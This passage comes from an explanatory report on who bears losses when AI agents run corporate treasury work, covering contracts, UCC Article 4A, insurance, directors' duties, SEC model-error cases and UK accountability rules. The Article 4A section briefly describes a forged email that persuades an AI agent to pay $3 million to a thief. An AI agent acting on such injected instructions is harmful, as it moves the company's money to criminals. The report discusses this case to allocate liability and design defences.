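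The false statement may also come from the vendor's own sales chatbot. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the Taskforce's view that a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as the business's own if the business presents the chatbot as speaking for it. Deceit would be harder to prove, because someone at the vendor must have intended customers to rely on the statement and either known it was false or not cared whether it was true.

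| What went wrong | Who probably pays | What the company must prove to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the approved markets failed | The company, $2 million | That a competent vendor's agent would have got out in time |
| Its own staff set a bad limit | The company, $2 million | Nothing would help, unless the software or its instructions were also at fault |
| An adviser recommended a bad limit | The adviser, up to $1.2 million; the company, the rest | That a competent adviser would have chosen a lower limit |
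| The platform let orders exceed the limit | The vendor, $1.2 million; the company, $800,000 | The promise, the setting and the order; also carelessness, if the vendor promised only reasonable care |
| The vendor misdescribed the product | The vendor, up to $2 million | A specific false statement, and reliance on it |

### Liability caps and customer-responsibility terms

The company may win its case and still recover very little, because software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the company pays $60,000 a year and loses $1.2 million because the vendor failed to enforce a limit, it could recover at most $60,000 under such a cap, or 5% of the loss. Many contracts also exclude lost profits, and some exclude investment losses, which are nearly all the losses a treasury agent could cause.

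English law only partly restricts such terms. A vendor can't exclude liability for its own fraud. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a cap in a vendor's standard terms must usually be reasonable, and a similar test applies to terms that exclude liability for misrepresentation. But judges are reluctant to strike down a cap that a business knowingly accepted, particularly if the business could have negotiated or bought insurance.

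Vendors have a reason to resist higher caps. A&O Shearman describes application developers as a "squeezed middle" because they may owe their customers money that they can't recover from the model's developer. A vendor that pays out $1.2 million after a model update breaks its software might recover only the equivalent of a few months' model fees from that developer.

The company can still ask for a separate, higher liability cap on one narrow promise, that the software will block orders above the limits. The vendor controls whether that promise is kept, and the company already knows the most it could lose. It should ask for a cap of $2 million, which matches its on-chain limit. If the vendor refuses to accept liability up to that amount, the refusal is some evidence that its hard limits are unreliable.

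Other terms make the customer responsible for whatever the agent does. Robinhood, the American retail broker, took this approach in a 2026 statement. This is fair when the customer chooses the agent, writes its instructions and sets the limits. It is less fair when the vendor's own checks fail, which a broad phrase such as "all activity by your agent" could also cover. English courts expect clear words before they let a business exclude liability for its own negligence, but the customer shouldn't rely on a judge to narrow the phrase. It can accept responsibility for its instructions and settings under a contract that leaves the vendor responsible for enforcing them.

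### Bank transfers under Article 4A

American law has detailed rules for a different kind of loss, in which the money goes to a thief. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the US states have enacted, governs most business transfers by wire. It allocates the loss in stages:

1. If the company authorised the payment order, the company bears the loss.
2. If it didn't, the bank must refund the money with interest, unless the two had agreed on a security procedure. In that case the company still bears the loss if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith, along with any written restrictions from the company.
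3. Even then, the bank must refund the money if the company proves that the thief didn't get in through the company's own staff, systems or information.

Article 4A doesn't mention AI agents, but it is fairly clear how the stages would apply to most of their mistakes.

| Event | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A forged email persuades the agent to send $3 million to a thief | The company, because it gave the agent the power to send payments |
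| A thief steals the agent's login from the company's server | The company, if the bank followed a reasonable procedure |
| A thief gets in through the bank's own systems | The bank |
| The bank pays an account outside a list that the company gave it as a written restriction | The bank |

In the forged-email case, the company might argue that it had authorised the agent to pay only approved accounts. That argument is weak if the restriction exists only in the agent's prompt or the company's validator, because Article 4A also binds a customer through ordinary agency law, including apparent authority. If the bank has the restriction in writing, the agent has no apparent authority to exceed it, and the bank can't show that it complied with the company's instructions. Registering the payee list with the bank can therefore also shift the loss to the bank if its block on other payees fails.

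The payee's name gives little protection. If the forged email pairs the fund's name with the thief's account number, the bank that receives the money may rely on the number alone, unless it knows the two don't match.

A company loses its right to interest on an unauthorised payment if it doesn't report the payment within a reasonable time, which can't exceed 90 days. If it still hasn't reported the payment after one year, it also loses its right to a refund. If a bank's error delays Friday's wages, the bank owes interest and certain expenses, but not knock-on losses unless it has agreed in writing to cover them.

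None of these rules covers a transfer that the agent signs with its own crypto wallet, because Article 4A applies only to orders sent to banks. The company would have to rely on its contract with the wallet provider, if it has one.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive appears to let claimants avoid liability caps and the need to prove negligence, because it makes manufacturers liable for defective products even when they are not at fault and expressly covers software and AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

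A company that loses $2 million because its AI agent is defective cannot recover the money under the EU's Product Liability Directive, because it is not an individual and its loss is purely financial. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used solely for professional purposes, or loss of data not used for professional purposes. The recitals state that purely financial loss does not by itself trigger liability. The EU has also dropped a separate proposal on AI liability, so the company would have to rely on its contract and on national law.

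Britain's equivalent, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, is narrower still. The Taskforce thinks the Act is unlikely to cover software that isn't part of a physical product, but the Law Commission is reviewing this.

### What insurers cover

Simmons & Simmons predicted in 2019 that firms would increasingly seek insurance for AI systems, and that insurers' conditions might become the standards for testing them. The reinsurer Munich Re now insures against AI models that perform worse than promised, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering similar cover through underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Such a policy could pay out if the agent's software failed to enforce a limit, but probably not if the agent worked as promised and the approved markets collapsed.

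Ordinary general liability and crime policies don't cover investment losses either. General liability insurance covers injury and physical damage, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI. Crime insurance covers theft, but standard American wording excludes virtual currency unless the company buys an extension.

Even for theft, cover depends on the policy's wording when a criminal tricks the company into paying. In 2018 a US appeals court held that Medidata's policy covered $4.8 million that its staff wired because of forged emails. Two years earlier, another appeals court had held that Apache's policy did not cover about $2.4 million sent to a fraudster, because the forged email was only incidental to payments the company had authorised. Many insurers now sell separate cover for this kind of deception, often with a much lower limit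 than the main policy. The wording may require that the criminal deceived an employee. If a company's AI agent can make payments without an employee's involvement, the company should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy also covers deception of the agent.

The vendor's insurance can matter more than the company's own. A start-up that owes $1.2 million for a failed limit may not have the money, so before signing, the company should ask for proof of professional liability cover for at least that amount. Even then, the insurer may not pay if the vendor knowingly lied about its product, because liability policies usually exclude dishonesty. The company's legal claim is strongest in that case, but it would have to collect from the vendor's own funds.

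## The duties of boards, managers and on-chain fund operators

The directors of the $50 million company may have to explain why they let an agent risk the money, whether or not the company recovers anything from its software vendor. Directors owe their duties to the company, and regulated managers also answer to a supervisor, so neither responsibility depends on a customer being able to sue. It is much less clear whom the operators of on-chain vaults answer to.

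### What directors must know when they approve the limits

Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, gives directors wide protection for decisions that turn out badly. Under its business judgement rule, courts presume that a decision was sound if the directors had no conflict of interest, informed themselves and acted in good faith.

Suppose the $50 million company's board allows the agent to lend up to $2 million on-chain. The directors have read in their board papers that the company could lose all of it, that the extra income is about $60,000 a year, and that software outside the agent enforces the cap. If the company loses the whole $2 million, a court would almost certainly not second-guess the vote, even if it thought $60,000 a poor reward for the risk.

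The protection is weaker for directors who didn't inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, based largely on a 20-minute oral presentation. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they were grossly negligent. A board that approves an "AI treasury programme" after a vendor's demonstration, without asking how much the agent could lose, takes a similar risk.

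Such directors still rarely pay from their own pockets. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware let companies exempt their directors from damages for careless decisions, and most large companies have done so. Shareholders must then usually prove disloyalty or bad faith. In a case about supervision, they must show that the directors set up no reporting system or knowingly ignored warnings from the one they had. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed most of a lawsuit against Citigroup's directors over the bank's mortgage losses, because misjudging a business risk isn't bad faith. A court would probably treat a loss within the agent's approved limits as a misjudged business risk too.

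An older Indiana case, *Brane v. Roth* (1992), is closer to treasury work. On their accountant's advice, the directors of a grain cooperative authorised its manager to hedge against price changes. He hedged only $20,050 against $7.3 million of grain sales, and the cooperative lost about $424,000. The court held the directors liable because they had relied on a manager with no hedging experience and hadn't learned enough about hedging to supervise him. The manager failed by doing too little, like the models that let cash run out in the lending simulation. A board therefore needs reports on what the agent failed to do as well as on breached limits.

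English law requires directors to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. It has no formal business judgement rule, but judges are slow to criticise honest commercial decisions. They are stricter about supervision. Barings bank collapsed in 1995 after one trader, Nick Leeson, lost £827 million while controlling both his trades and the records of them. London managers had kept sending him cash without understanding why he needed it. The judge who disqualified three former directors held that directors may delegate tasks but must still supervise the work. A company repeats part of Barings' mistake if it gives an AI agent both of the logins needed to release a payment.

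Treasurers have their own duties. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that corporate officers must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upwards. Many American public bodies have investment policies that relieve staff of personal responsibility for a fall in an investment's value if they followed the policy, used due diligence and promptly reported anything unexpected. At companies listed in the US, the chief financial officer must also certify financial reports and the controls behind them, which would include controls over an agent that moves cash.

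The board should approve the largest tolerable loss, the permitted instruments and the procedure for loosening limits, but it doesn't need to set every cap. The minutes should record what the board knew. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and carefully chosen experts. The statute refers to persons, so it probably doesn't protect directors who rely on an agent's report about its own performance unless an officer has checked it.

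### AXA Rosenberg's coding error

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has penalised investment advisers over faulty models used to choose clients' investments, but it has brought no known case over an AI agent that managed a company's cash.

AXA Rosenberg managed money with a model that made investment decisions largely without human involvement. One part, the risk model, estimated risks, and another, the optimiser, weighed them against expected returns. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), two programmers linked a new version of the risk model to the optimiser in April 2007. Some risk figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the code did not convert them to the same unit. A risk of 5% could arrive as 0.05 and count for a hundredth of what it should. Nobody independently checked the programmers' code, and the firm's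 simulations did not reveal the error.

An employee found the error in June 2009 and proposed fixing it at once. A senior official told staff to keep quiet and wait for the next version of the model. That October, a director asked the official about the model's poor results, and the official replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. Staff corrected the error between September and November, but some members of the committee that authorised the correction didn't know there had been an error. Clients learned of it in April 2010, after the SEC announced an inspection.

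The error cost 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios about $217 million. The firm repaid that sum and paid a $25 million penalty. The SEC (2011) separately charged Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, with ordering the concealment. He paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry, without admitting or denying the findings. A senior executive who had wanted the chief executive to be told about the error, and who later cooperated with investigators, was not charged. The SEC (2012) described the two cases as its first involving errors in a quantitative investment model.

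The firm already had a rule that should have prevented the concealment. Staff had to tell the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel about any control failure that caused an actual loss of $25,000 or a potential loss of $100,000. But a small group around Rosenberg controlled the model, and none of them had compliance duties. A treasury should let the person who finds an agent's error report it directly to someone who neither built the agent nor gets credit for its results.

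### Schwab and Two Sigma

Schwab's automated portfolios held part of each client's money in cash by design, not because of a coding error. Schwab's bank lent out the cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's own analysis showed that the cash would reduce clients' returns in most market conditions without reducing their risk.

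Clients had also sued over the portfolios, but a federal judge dismissed their class action on 7 June 2022. Six days later, the SEC announced that three Schwab subsidiaries would pay about $187 million, as ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads* (2022) reports. AXA Rosenberg's investors, by contrast, won a separate $65 million settlement, according to Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011).

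In the Two Sigma case, announced in January 2025, employees of the New York investment manager had found by March 2019 that staff could change settings in its live trading models without adequate controls. The firm didn't fix this until August 2023. In the meantime, a researcher made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments it would not otherwise have made.

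Two Sigma's two advisory firms paid $45 million each in penalties and repaid clients $165 million. Two Sigma told InvestmentNews that it had reported the problem itself in 2023 and promptly compensated clients (*NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*). The SEC and federal prosecutors later charged the researcher with fraud.

| Case | Fault | Repayment | Penalty | Held responsible |
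|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | Coding error that a senior official hid | $217 million of clients' losses | $25 million, plus $2.5 million from the founder | Three firms and the founder |
| Schwab | Undisclosed conflict of interest in the portfolios' design | About $52 million of Schwab's gains, with interest | $135 million | Three subsidiaries |
| Two Sigma | Known weakness left open for four years | $165 million to affected funds and accounts | $90 million | Two firms; the researcher in separate cases |

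AXA Rosenberg's repayment covered its clients' losses from the whole period of the error, including the two years when nobody knew about it. Its penalty was about 12% of those losses, while Two Sigma's was about 55% of what it repaid and Schwab's was about 2.6 times the gains it gave up. These ratios show that the size of the loss didn't determine the penalty, but they don't give a scale of fines, because the settlements were negotiated and made years apart.

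In each case, the SEC mainly faulted people for hiding or neglecting something they knew. Honest ignorance isn't a complete defence, though. The SEC also faulted AXA Rosenberg's research company for releasing the code without sufficient quality control, before anyone had discovered the error.

These rules bind investment advisers and don't apply to a manufacturer that invests its own cash. They would apply to an American adviser that the manufacturer hired to run an agent. Such an agent could easily have all three faults. It could read "0.04" as 0.04%, prefer a fund that pays the agent's vendor a commission, or use a settings file that too many people can edit.

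### Named managers in Britain

SEC cases often end with a firm paying and no executive named. Britain tries to establish in advance which executive is accountable through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, under which each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The regime covers banks, insurers, investment managers and other authorised financial firms. Britain introduced it in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis, according to the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026).

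Under the regime's duty of responsibility, the regulator can hold a senior manager liable only if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where the breach happened, and that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

A 2023 case shows how this can work for technology that a manager neither built nor fully understood. TSB bank had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for relying on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure that TSB checked them properly. The authority didn't expect him to predict each software fault.

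The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a financial regulator, asked its executive director Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, appeared on 6 July 2026. It describes five roles for people who work with AI, as Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) explain in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*. An operator asks the AI for help, a collaborator plans and acts with it, and a consultant guides it while it leads. An approver signs off on key steps the AI has prepared, and an observer monitors the AI as it carries out approved actions.

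Mills concludes that the senior managers regime works well for the first three roles. He sees it coming under strain in the approver and observer roles, where opaque models that drift over time could make it hard to identify which manager was really responsible, or to prove that they took reasonable steps. A treasurer who approves an agent's term deposits is an approver, and one who lets it sweep cash on its own is an observer, so most of the delegation a treasury would want falls under these two harder roles.

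Mills doesn't recommend new senior management roles, and none of the organisations that responded to his review wanted to change the regime's basic model. He suggests better testing tools and clearer guidance on reasonable steps. Kirk and colleagues warn wholesale firms not to assume the findings apply to them, because the review concerns retail finance. The regime doesn't cover an ordinary company's treasury.

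A week later the UK government published the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), sometimes called the Treasury's plan. Two industry executives, Rees and Dhawan, wrote it independently after the government appointed them as AI champions. They want to keep the existing principles but ask regulators to explain how the senior managers regime and other rules apply to common uses of AI agents. For payments, they want a legal framework that sets out who is accountable when an agent transacts, standard ways to verify an agent's identity, and rules for settling disputes. The government has since changed, but techUK, in *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan and the Mansion House Agenda 2026* (2026), expects the work to continue.

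Managers still have little detailed official guidance. In October, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that it shed little light on what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). In November, the FCA reminded firms that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for AI agents, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. The FCA's reminder did not specify how much checking is enough.

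Law firms have filled part of the gap with advice. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* warns firms that having a person "in the loop" won't be enough. A firm should be able to show what that person should do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, and how it records their challenges. J.P. Morgan's nine-second approval would be hard to defend by that standard, unless the firm could show that the limit behind it was the real control.

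### Vault curators and token holders

The people who set the limits for on-chain funds may have no statement of responsibilities and no supervisor. When Stream Finance collapsed, most of the losses fell on depositors in lending markets. Vault curators had approved markets that accepted Stream's token as collateral. Curators usually take a percentage of depositors' interest and rarely promise to repay losses.

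Compensation depended mostly on whether anyone had the money and was willing to pay. Elixir, whose dollar token Stream had partly backed, said it had redeemed the tokens of about 80% of holders other than Stream, and that the rest could exchange theirs for USDC. Lenders in markets with worthless collateral had no such issuer to compensate them.

The Aave price error in March 2026 cost less, and it was clearer who had made which decisions. Aave's token holders had authorised the automated program, and Chaos Labs operated it for a fee. Chaos Labs announced that the borrowers, who had lost about $1 million, would be repaid partly from sums recovered after the liquidations and otherwise from Aave's treasury. Token holders bore whatever share the treasury paid, although the mistake was made by a contractor they had hired. The borrowers could be repaid because the loss was small relative to Aave's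 treasury. The far larger deficit from the KelpDAO theft was still on Aave's books nearly five months later.

| Event | Who decided | Who earned money | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream Finance, 2025 | Stream and its outside manager; curators, who approved the markets | Curators, through a share of interest | Mostly lenders, with limited compensation |
| Aave price error, 2026 | Token holders, who authorised the program; Chaos Labs, which ran it | Chaos Labs, through its fee; liquidators | Borrowers at first, then partly Aave's treasury |

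A curator who shares in the interest but not in the losses has a reason to take too much risk. Suppose a curator takes 10% of the interest on a $10 million vault. A safe market pays 5%, so the curator earns $50,000 and depositors earn $450,000. A risky market pays 12% but has a 10% chance each year of losing everything, including that year's interest. The curator's expected fee rises to $108,000 (90% of $120,000), while depositors can expect to lose $28,000. If the curator had to bear the first $600,000 of any loss, its expected income from the risky market would fall to $48,000, slightly less than the $50,000 from the safe one. Reputation also restrains curators, but a new curator with little reputation to lose may still take the risk.

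No court or regulator appears to have treated a vault curator as an investment manager. The closest SEC cases involve other operators of on-chain pools. In 2023 the SEC charged BarnBridge DAO, an organisation of token holders, with running its yield pools as unregistered investment companies. BarnBridge gave up nearly $1.5 million, and its two founders paid $125,000 each. In 2024 the SEC charged Rari Capital and its founders with misleading investors, among other violations. Rari had advertised pools that would automatically move money to the highest yields, but a person often had to start the moves, and Rari sometimes failed to do so. In both cases the SEC could identify the founders, and neither case established what care a curator owes when choosing markets.

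European law leaves a similar gap. The EU's rules on cryptoassets regulate portfolio management, but define it as managing each client's portfolio under that client's own mandate. A curator runs one pool for everyone, which doesn't clearly fit that definition. The recitals exclude services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary, but a named company that sets caps and collects fees would struggle to qualify.

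A curator who chooses other people's investments for a percentage of the income does much the same job as a fund manager and should owe a similar duty of care. Curators can argue that they differ from fund managers because the contract prevents them from taking the money, and depositors can see every position and leave. This argument is reasonable for a vault that lends against ether, but weak for one that accepted Stream's token, because nobody outside Stream could see what backed it, and depositors couldn't leave once the markets had run out of cash.

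Token holders may be personally liable for the debts of an organisation that has no legal form, because American courts may treat it as a general partnership. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed on that basis against Lido DAO, which runs a service for earning rewards on ether, and three investment firms that had allegedly taken part in governing it. The judge did not decide whether the firms owed anything. A company that votes on an on-chain project's limits could face the same argument. An organisation with a formal board, such as the Ethereum Foundation, at least has identifiable people with legal duties.

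Before depositing, a treasury should find out which legal entity acts as curator, which country it is based in, and whether it accepts a duty of care in writing. If it accepts none, the treasury should assume it will bear any loss itself.

### Whether named responsibility is fair

Critics object that holding a manager responsible for software whose choices nobody can predict is unfair. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for how the nearest human can take the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. A treasurer could easily end up in that position if the company names them as responsible for an agent that the board bought and the vendor runs.

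Defenders of named responsibility can reply that the manager chose the limits. The chief financial officer of the $50 million company can't know which approved market the agent will use, but does know that the agent can't put more than $2 million on-chain. Allowing $10 million when the company could afford to lose only $2 million would have been a mistake whatever the agent did. An agent's unpredictability is a reason to set tighter limits, or not to use it at all.

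That reply is convincing only for a manager who had the choice. It fails if the board set the caps, or if the treasurer had to approve 100 orders a day with no authority to reduce the number. It is also weaker when a limit that passed proper tests fails because of a hidden fault, or when the agent does harm that no cap covers, such as leaving a tax bill unpaid. Companies can avoid much of this unfairness by dividing responsibility in advance. The owner of each limit answers for its value, whoever tests the controls answers for the tests, and the treasurer answers for acting on warnings.

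A duty to take reasonable steps is also much fairer than automatic liability for every loss, which would give managers a strong reason to hide errors. But it is fair only if managers can find out beforehand roughly which steps are reasonable, and in Britain they still can't be sure. Vault curators have less reason than most managers to object to such a duty, since they choose the markets, set the caps and take a share of the income. Yet they are the least likely to have a named duty to anyone.
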